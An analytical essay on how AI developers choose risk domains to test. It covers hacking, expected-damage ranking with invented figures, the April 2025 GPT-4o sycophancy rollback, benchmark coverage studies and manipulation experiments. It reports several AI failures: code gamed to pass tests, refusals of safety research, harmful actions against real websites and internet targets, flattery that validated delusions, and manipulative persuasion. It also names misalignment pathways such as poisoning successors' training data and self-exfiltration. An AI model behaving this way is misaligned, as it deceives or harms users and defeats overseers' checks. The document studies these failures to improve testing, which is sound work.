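Hacking was not one of the four threats in February or July, but Anthropic still tests for it and reports the results in its system cards. Anthropic also publishes a separate series on how criminals and other attackers use its models, which includes its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from September. The series estimates how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of real attacks, which a test before release cannot do, but its evidence is available only after someone has misused a model.

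Claude Mythos Preview made this arrangement harder to defend. Its April system card described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". By June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was citing the model as proof that cyber risks, which were not on the list, were no longer theoretical. Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow* quotes him on "very real risks" to cybersecurity, which could disrupt financial systems, critical infrastructure and national security. He added that biological risks, which were on the list, "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy, also on the list, might not be far behind.

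The list may still be right, because Anthropic ranks threats by how bad and how likely they are, not by which comes first. A wave of cyberattacks could do great damage and still be far less harmful than a new pandemic. Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough, but he still finds its exclusion odd. Anthropic had tests for hacking, so it had not overlooked the threat.

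Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking like the one OpenAI applied to Astra. Anthropic can still decide to hold a model back, but it has not said in advance which result would make it do so.

The security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own in the August report, yet still accounts for more of the report's changes than any other subject. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because of cyber incidents, including a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took harmful action against real targets on the internet. The company believed its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating as a precaution.

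### A ranking with invented numbers

Anthropic's first criterion resembles a standard calculation, and a footnote in the February report spells it out. The expected damage of a threat is the probability of each possible harm times its size, added up over all the harms:

*expected damage = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + …*

Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Its list is much longer than Anthropic's, but its probabilities are still opinions.

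The following example shows how much depends on them. All the numbers are invented, and each domain has only one possible harm.

| Domain | Chance of the harm in a year | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| Hacking | 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Market manipulation | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |

A developer with time for one thorough assessment would choose biology and leave market manipulation until last.

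Suppose the 1% for market manipulation combines two guesses. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the skill to rig a market. If it does, they put the chance of serious harm at 20%, and otherwise at zero. Multiplying 5% by 20% gives 1%. But if the model does have the skill, the true chance of harm is 20%, the expected damage is $10 billion, and market manipulation should have been ranked first instead of last.

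A quick exploratory test could show whether the model is skilled at market manipulation. Suppose the test costs $200,000, and that safeguards would halve the risk but cost $1 billion in delays and lost business. Without the test, adding the safeguards looks like a mistake, since they would save only $250 million on average. If the team knew the model had the skill, they would save $5 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion.

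Suppose too that the test detects the skill only half the time but never raises a false alarm. The chance that it finds the skill is then 2.5%, and 2.5% of $4 billion is $100 million, or 500 times what the test costs. Even if the team had overestimated the chance that the model has the skill a hundredfold, the test would be worth $1 million, five times its cost.

Ranking domains by expected damage shows where the danger is greatest, but another test may teach the developer more in a lower-ranked domain. In biology, the developer may already have strong safeguards and a good idea of what the model can do, so one more virology quiz would probably change nothing. A test that is easy to run is most useful where the team knows little and a surprising result would change its plans.

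Other people would bear nearly all of the $50 billion in damage, while the developer would pay for both the test and the safeguards, so a company that counted only its own losses might reasonably skip the test. There could also be thousands of domains like market manipulation, and someone still has to decide which of them are worth even a cheap test.

### Is the list complete?

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, makes the general objection to this kind of testing. It argues that developers who use tests to show that a model is safe rely on assumptions they often leave unstated. One is that their threat modelling is comprehensive. If a developer has overlooked a way for the model to cause great harm, the model can pass every test and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers declare and justify such assumptions, and to halt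 development where the justification is inadequate. They doubt that developers can currently justify many of them.

Anthropic's chief executive has made a similar argument against early regulation. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early laws risked "missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". A company that drew up its own list in those years faced the same uncertainty, although it can revise a list faster than a legislature can amend a law.

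In its August report Anthropic does declare the assumption, at least for misalignment. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the report then splits the total risk into three parts:

*total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose*

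Anthropic has to show that each part of the risk is low. Its argument about other pathways appears under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The guide summarises the argument as saying that the company thought hard about what could go wrong and these eight pathways were the best it could come up with, which the guide calls unsatisfying. The argument is also narrower than the one Barnett and Thiergart ask for, because it covers routes to a single threat and doesn't address whether the four threats are the right ones.

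Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic built its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it would do against a ninth. It would be better evidence if the eight were like a "held out test set", meaning examples that a developer keeps out of training to check how well a model handles new cases.

The best defense of Anthropic's short list is that nobody can list every threat, so a developer need only claim that its existing tests and safeguards would catch most of the dangers it left out. This is fairly convincing for safeguards, because controls that stop thieves from stealing a model work whether the thieves want to make a pathogen or rig markets. It is much less convincing for capability evaluations, because a model's score in virology is very weak evidence of its skill at trading.

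Anthropic also reported in February that the problems it saw in released models had generally shown up in testing first. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code that passed a software test without solving the underlying problem. This track record is evidence in favor of Anthropic's testing, but it comes from ordinary problems that users notice and report. Mowshowitz cites a less reassuring case, in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

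Barnett and Thiergart would probably not accept the weaker claim, since they want development to stop until a developer can properly justify its assumptions. The disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of proof, and more testing of the listed threats will not settle it. Better evidence would come from people who search for problems without using Anthropic's list. Before Claude Opus 4.5's release, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model occasionally refused, for dubious reasons, to help with certain AI safety research. In February, this was the closest thing Anthropic knew of to a problem that its own tests had missed.

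## Flattery in GPT-4o: a known problem missing from the release tests

OpenAI has a much clearer example of a problem that its own tests missed. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea a user proposed, including delusional and destructive ones. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report that the model wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

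The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By OpenAI's account, staff monitored early usage over the weekend and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted less than a week, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

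### How the flattery got into the model

During reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's answers on several signals and decides how much each signal counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. The update included other changes too, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and these other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

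An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intends it.

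Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. Those trials could not show the changes' combined effect, so OpenAI had to rely on checks of the finished model to catch the problem.

### Why each check missed it

The finished model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, but none of them tested for sycophancy. A model can solve math problems correctly and still overpraise a dull poem.

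The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. Users who receive sycophantic answers usually mean no harm, and the damage comes from the model agreeing with them. Tests on suicide and health were more relevant, since some of the people the model flattered were in distress, but these tests covered only a few subjects. OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

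The small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as one measure in such trials, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. The trial was therefore a poor independent check, because a model that had learned to get approval through flattery would also get it in the trial.

Expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good test metrics than to a few people's impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

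A New York Times investigation gives a less forgiving account of this last step. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, reports that the version was known inside the company as "HH" and won the trials because users came back to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone called it sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. If that is right, the team had identified the problem by name, and OpenAI's "slightly off" understates the warning. In both accounts, people noticed something wrong, but favourable user data outweighed their concerns.

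The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These figures do not measure the harm done by the April update, which was live for only a few days. The March version that OpenAI restored flattered users less, but it also had problems with sycophancy.

### A rule without a test

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to act, already discouraged flattery. The version dated April 11, two weeks before the rollout, had a section called "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). The model was not supposed to tell white lies or change its position just to agree with the user, and it was supposed to act like a "firm sounding board" when someone asked for criticism.

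In one of the section's worked examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A good answer includes praise for what works, a suggested improvement and a mention of the pattern. An answer with only praise breaks the rule. A tester could easily have turned this example into a test item, because the document already supplied the question, a good answer and a bad one.

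Sycophancy was also a known research problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It was researching related behaviours, such as mirroring a user's views and encouraging emotional reliance, but none of that work was yet part of the release process.

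This was mainly the fourth kind of blind spot, in which a developer receives a warning and releases the model anyway. OpenAI had also ranked the domain too low, so the testers had no score to set against the A/B results, which made their warning easier to dismiss. OpenAI had not failed to imagine the problem, and the behaviour was not too hard to test, since OpenAI published a sycophancy test a little over three months later.

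OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have caught the sycophancy, because it covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. Sycophancy is a tendency rather than a capability, and its harms are usually personal and gradual. OpenAI admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the risks it tracked. Detecting harms below the framework's severity threshold therefore depended on this weaker process, even in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

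### What OpenAI changed

On May 2, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over problems of behaviour and personality, even if the evidence was only indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, to consider an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The commitment to act on testers' impressions mattered most for this case because it might catch faults that have no test, while the new sycophancy evaluations would catch a repeat of the same fault.

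Outsiders can check the promise about tests more easily. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025) has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke sycophantic answers, then scored the replies (lower is better). The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

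These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to do well on a particular measure without becoming equally candid in general. The results from live traffic are more reassuring than those from the fixed test because users chose the subjects, but they were preliminary.

The same system card identified the next gap. OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency was especially hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and that it was consulting clinicians and other researchers on definitions and methods. GPT-5 went out without a finished test for it. By October the company had one, along with a test of how the model responds to signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and it ran both on the August version of ChatGPT's default model in retrospect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers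 that complied with company policy:

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations went wrong. They do show that a serious weakness went unmeasured in a model released three months after the company had promised to take such behaviour more seriously. The test for sycophancy did not cover emotional reliance, though the two are closely related.

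OpenAI then made emotional reliance a standard test, a change it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. It published the first new results on November 12, 2025, in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. Both models did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the versions they replaced. Live measurements indicated an improvement for Thinking, the reasoning model, with high statistical confidence. They suggested a decline for Instant, the more conversational model, but with low confidence.

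OpenAI released both models and said it would keep investigating. The release may have been reasonable, since the declines were small and the Instant model still did better than the August version. But the company did not say how large a decline would have stopped the launch. The addendum also contains no sycophancy score, so readers could not compare GPT-5.1 with the August results.

The tests have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model, responding to what it writes, and a grader checks every answer instead of only the last. This method suits testing for emotional reliance, which may build up over many exchanges. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ran a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18.

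### What benchmarks and company reports cover

The GPT-4o case is only one release by one company. Two larger studies looked at which risks public tests and company reports cover.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared popular benchmarks with a list of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks that these companies used, plus Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. The researchers checked an AI model's judgement against 597 questions labelled by human experts, then used the model to identify which capabilities and tendencies each question tested.

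On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. A question could count towards more than one category. The totals were very uneven:

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
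| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the large numbers of questions partly reflect convenience. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects that all five companies used. Prandi and colleagues counted a question as a test of hallucination if a wrong answer would be a false statement, but a model that gets a chemistry question wrong has not necessarily made anything up. Most of the 813 questions on "misalignment with human intent" tested knowledge of ethical theories, so a sycophantic model could answer them all correctly.

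The study left out specialised and private tests, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic use for hacking and biology, so the zeros do not mean that nobody tested for these dangers. The study shows what a developer would miss by relying on famous benchmarks, which are cheap to run and let it compare its model with other developers' models. Sycophancy is not one of the 22 categories, so a developer could have tested for all of them and still released the April update.

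*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on how much detail they gave about evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant that a report did not mention an evaluation of the subject, and 3 meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

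That comparison favors the outside studies because the researchers found many of them by searching for evaluations of each subject. A study that ignored privacy would not have appeared in the search for privacy, while a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. Still, the low average for developers is informative by itself, and some of their reporting has become worse. Environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 from the third quarter of 2025. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but the researchers also found declines when they compared successive models from the same company.

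Companies had reported environmental costs for years and then largely stopped, which suggests that habit alone doesn't determine the list and that a familiar subject can disappear when incentives change. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because it had become a "touchy subject" that could make them look bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations.

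Ten interviews cannot establish how a whole industry makes decisions, and the scores cover only what companies published, though they may have tested more. But the explanation fits the GPT-4o case quite well. Before the update, a sycophancy test would have counted against a version that users liked. After the public complaints, sycophancy could damage the company's reputation, and the next major system card had a section on it. The study's own list of seven subjects also omits sycophancy.

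### Finding domains in real conversations

Developers can use records of how people use a model to choose test domains, instead of relying on an old list. OpenAI drew this lesson itself, writing that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Regularly counting the subjects people raised might have revealed the change before April 2025 and given the company a reason to test how its model handled advice.

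Anthropic has since published a count of this kind in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, which came to about 639,000 after it kept only unique users. An automated classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Just over three-quarters of those were about health, careers, relationships or personal finance.

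A second classifier measured sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

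Anthropic chose to work on relationships first, even though the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic. They therefore accounted for about 3% of all guidance conversations and a third of the sycophancy the company found, more than any other subject. Setting priorities this way is sensible if the harm in each conversation is similar, but it could mislead if a rarer subject, such as the right dose of a medicine, carried a much greater risk.

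Pushback from users also appeared to be a cause. Users disputed Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% of conversations on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they did not. Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training its next models. It then tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects.

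Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of this improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. Claude's users are not representative of the public. Another Claude model did the grading, and staff checked only a few of its grades by hand to protect privacy. If the grader has the weakness it was meant to detect, the true rates could be higher than 9%, 25% and 38%.

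The study is better evidence that conversations can reveal subjects to test than that they can reveal new kinds of behaviour. Anthropic already knew about sycophancy and built a classifier to detect it, then used the conversations to find where it was most common. It would not have had a classifier for a behaviour that nobody had named. The conversations also suggested other subjects to test. People asked about immigration, infant care, medication and debt, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional. Anthropic now plans evaluations for these high-stakes subjects.

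Usage data also become available only after a developer has released a model, so the first users encounter the problem before the company can measure it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to use data from an earlier model to test a later one before release. OpenAI removes identifying details from people's conversations with the earlier model and has the new model write the next answer. It then searches the answers for new kinds of failure and estimates how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur after release. Because the conversations are real, the new model is also less likely to identify them as a test.

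In trials with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. OpenAI has started using it before releases. For GPT-5.5, the company replayed conversations from GPT-5.4 and estimated, for example, that 0.056% of the new model's answers might break its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

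A replay of this kind could plausibly have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 update. OpenAI had many conversations with the earlier GPT-4o, and comparing the two versions' replies side by side might have shown that the new one praised and agreed with users much more often. Someone would still have had to see this as a fault, even though users in the trial had seen it as an improvement.

Another weakness of replays is that the new model writes only the next answer in a conversation that an older model shaped, so they cannot show how a person changes after weeks of flattery. They are also unlikely to reveal a new ability, because few people ask a model for something they have learned it cannot do.

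## Manipulation: dropped by one developer, then required by law

OpenAI began tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, in December 2023. It stopped nine days before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. In July 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice that obliges its signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and in September Google DeepMind added the same risk to its own list. Google's researchers use "manipulation" to mean only persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by inventing a deadline or playing on guilt.

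### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI explained the decision in one paragraph of its April 2025 framework. Its Model Spec already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and it had built safeguards to support that rule. It would keep studying how persuasive its models were and investigating people who used them for influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). OpenAI also believed many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were state bills in Florida and California on recording where AI-made content comes from, and its work with C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for these records.

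Finally, OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, without saying which of the five it failed. Severity is the most likely, because OpenAI's paragraph refers to the framework's definition of severe harm, and a propaganda campaign seldom kills thousands of people in a way anyone can trace. Persuasion also fits poorly with the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since a misled voter can learn the truth later. But a domain needs only one plausible scenario to count as severe. For example, a campaign that turned much of a population against vaccination during an epidemic could kill thousands of people, and that harm could not be remedied.

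Instead of dropping persuasion from the framework, OpenAI could have made it a Research Category, as it did with nuclear and radiological weapons in the same revision. OpenAI kept its other work on persuasion, but the revised framework did not require it to develop a test.

### Google DeepMind adds the domain

On September 22, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's decision. The company builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and reasonably result in additional harm on a severe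 scale.

Flynn and colleagues briefly explain the new level as an application of research Google had already done on how generative AI manipulates people. Google has not published an equivalent of OpenAI's five criteria. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company uses its own lists of risks, its own experts and outside research to pick the domains where severe risks seem most likely to arise.

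Google labels the level "exploratory", calls the research nascent, and notes that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society has defences against it. OpenAI might make many of the same points against the domain, since its criteria treat slow and reversible harm as a reason to leave a domain out. Google keeps the domain on its list and uses the same facts to argue against very costly protection for the model's weights.

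In April 2026 Google added lower warning levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. It set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation. This is a little odd, because the less extreme harms from manipulation are more likely.

### Testing manipulation on people

Google first reported a manipulation test of this kind with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. In the study, 421 people talked to a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded whether each person was willing to sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

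Google compared the groups with an odds ratio. As an invented example, suppose 40% of the chatbot group and 25% of the card readers changed their minds. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, for the chatbot group and 25 to 75, or 0.33, for the card readers. Dividing 0.67 by 0.33 gives an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot worked no better than the cards.

Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures by a statistically significant margin, but it showed no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported that the results did not come near its alert threshold, the point at which it would investigate further. In its account of the test, Google didn't specify how large an effect would have crossed that threshold. The study could also easily have missed an improvement of three or four percentage points between the two models, because even with 421 people talking to each model,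 the difference between two rates near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven points.

The new model used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more effective. Because the Critical Capability Level is about misuse, Google based its verdict mainly on how much people's views and behaviour changed, rather than on how often the model used these techniques.

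*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) then reported a much larger version of the study, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Across nine experiments, about a third of the participants read cards. Another third talked to a model told to use manipulative techniques. The rest talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive anyone.

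Participants could also back their new opinions with their own money. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and then chose whether to stake a small real bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations that asked for donations. The results varied a good deal by domain:

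| Domain | Effect of the model, compared with reading cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their opinion, and more agreed to sign a petition. No clear effect on donations. |
| Finance | More people strengthened or reversed their opinion, and more staked their bonus. No clear effect on requests to see an adviser. |
| Health | More people reversed their preference, but only when the model had orders to manipulate. No clear effect on what they did next. |

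The weak result for health may be due as much to the cards as to the model. Participants took the health cards for reviews by focus groups, and these cards were more persuasive than those in other domains. The model's built-in caution about health may also have made it dull, since people rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested only British volunteers on politics, as Google did for the release of Gemini 3 Pro, would have learned little about investors or Indian users.

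Akbulut and colleagues also had an AI judge look for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet in most comparisons, the model changed people's minds and behaviour about equally often with and without those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, though this doesn't show that they caused it. So developers can't substitute an automated count of manipulative replies for a study with hundreds of people, even though the count is much cheaper.

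Earlier experiments may help explain the result. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models persuaded people mainly by filling their replies with facts. Personalizing the message or using a bigger model mattered less. Another 2025 study, by Lin and colleagues, found that AI agents won over voters in the US, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. If models persuade mainly with facts, a test that measures whether people change their minds is largely a test of ordinary persuasion. A model that convinces a voter with accurate figures scores as well as one that deceives them. Akbulut and colleagues accept this, which is why they call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

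So a developer can find out before release whether a new model changes minds more than cards do and, with enough participants, more than the last model did. It can't find out how much harm will follow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot changes the vote of 2% of the people who discuss an election with it. If one voter in ten does so in a country with 50 million voters, the chatbot changes 100,000 votes. An experiment can estimate only the 2%, and it does so with paid volunteers who know they are in a study. The one in ten depends on how people use the product, which the company learns after release. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in Google's experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

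OpenAI could fairly say that such a test fails its *measurable* criterion, which requires a test to "closely track" severe harm. But OpenAI includes AI self-improvement among its tracked categories despite a similar gap between scores and harm, so difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason for dropping persuasion.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The law's drafters have already chosen some of the test domains for developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means.

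According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't drop manipulation because it fails the company's own criteria, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

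Signatories must also look for other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, gives examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, a company must write scenarios of how the harm could come about. This is threat modelling with a required search for risks beforehand. Most of the twelve safety policies that Stelling and colleagues graded had scored near zero on that kind of search.

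The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model for unexpected behaviour as well as running fixed tests. METR (2025) included it in an example framework based on the Code. This testing is meant to improve understanding of a risk the company is already assessing, so a developer could do it entirely within hacking or biology, without testing anything outside the four named risks. The duty to look for other risks is wider, but it depends on the company to think of them.

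It is hard to say whether the Code influenced Google. Google's domains now closely match the Code's four, and it added manipulation ten weeks after the Code came out. But Flynn and colleagues do not mention the Code, and the manipulation research behind Google's new level dates from 2024. Interest in the domain also extended beyond Europe and the companies subject to its law. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which includes persuasion and manipulation among the seven areas it assesses.

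### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's list

The law's influence on OpenAI is much clearer, because the company had so recently dropped manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's SB 53. It covers the Code's four risks, including manipulation.

It also sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. It covers any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet the legal threshold but be far below OpenAI's.

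The document includes manipulation because the Code names it. The lower bar explains little of its inclusion, since a campaign that shifts public opinion over a year is not a single incident, and nobody can measure a distorted election in deaths or property damage.

OpenAI has done little with the category so far. For each of the other three risks, it estimates the severity and probability of harm and describes three tiers of capability, with examples. It does neither for manipulation, which has only a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company suggests that "system level mitigations", such as watching how people use a model after release, may deal with the danger better than evaluations before release.

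That preference makes more sense given how OpenAI defines the danger. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, in which somebody uses a model to produce material for other people to read. Such a campaign can leave traces across many accounts, which monitoring may find but a test of one conversation would not. Google's definition is about a model that changes the beliefs of the person talking to it, which suits an experiment with volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues expressly exclude the use of AI for influence campaigns, so their results don't settle whether OpenAI could test for those before release.

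But monitoring for malicious accounts is a poor defence against a chatbot that manipulates its own user, because there may be no malicious account to find. It also starts only after people are using the model. Monitoring and a study like Google's mostly cover different dangers, so OpenAI's argument for monitoring is a weak reason not to run such a study.

The Code may make OpenAI's position harder to keep. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a developer can conclusively rule out a risk by simpler means. King points out that Google has released all the materials others need to repeat its experiments. A regulator could reasonably treat those experiments as the state of the art and ask OpenAI why it doesn't run them. OpenAI has promised to review its governance framework at least once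 a year and to draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code.

### A longer list or more testing?

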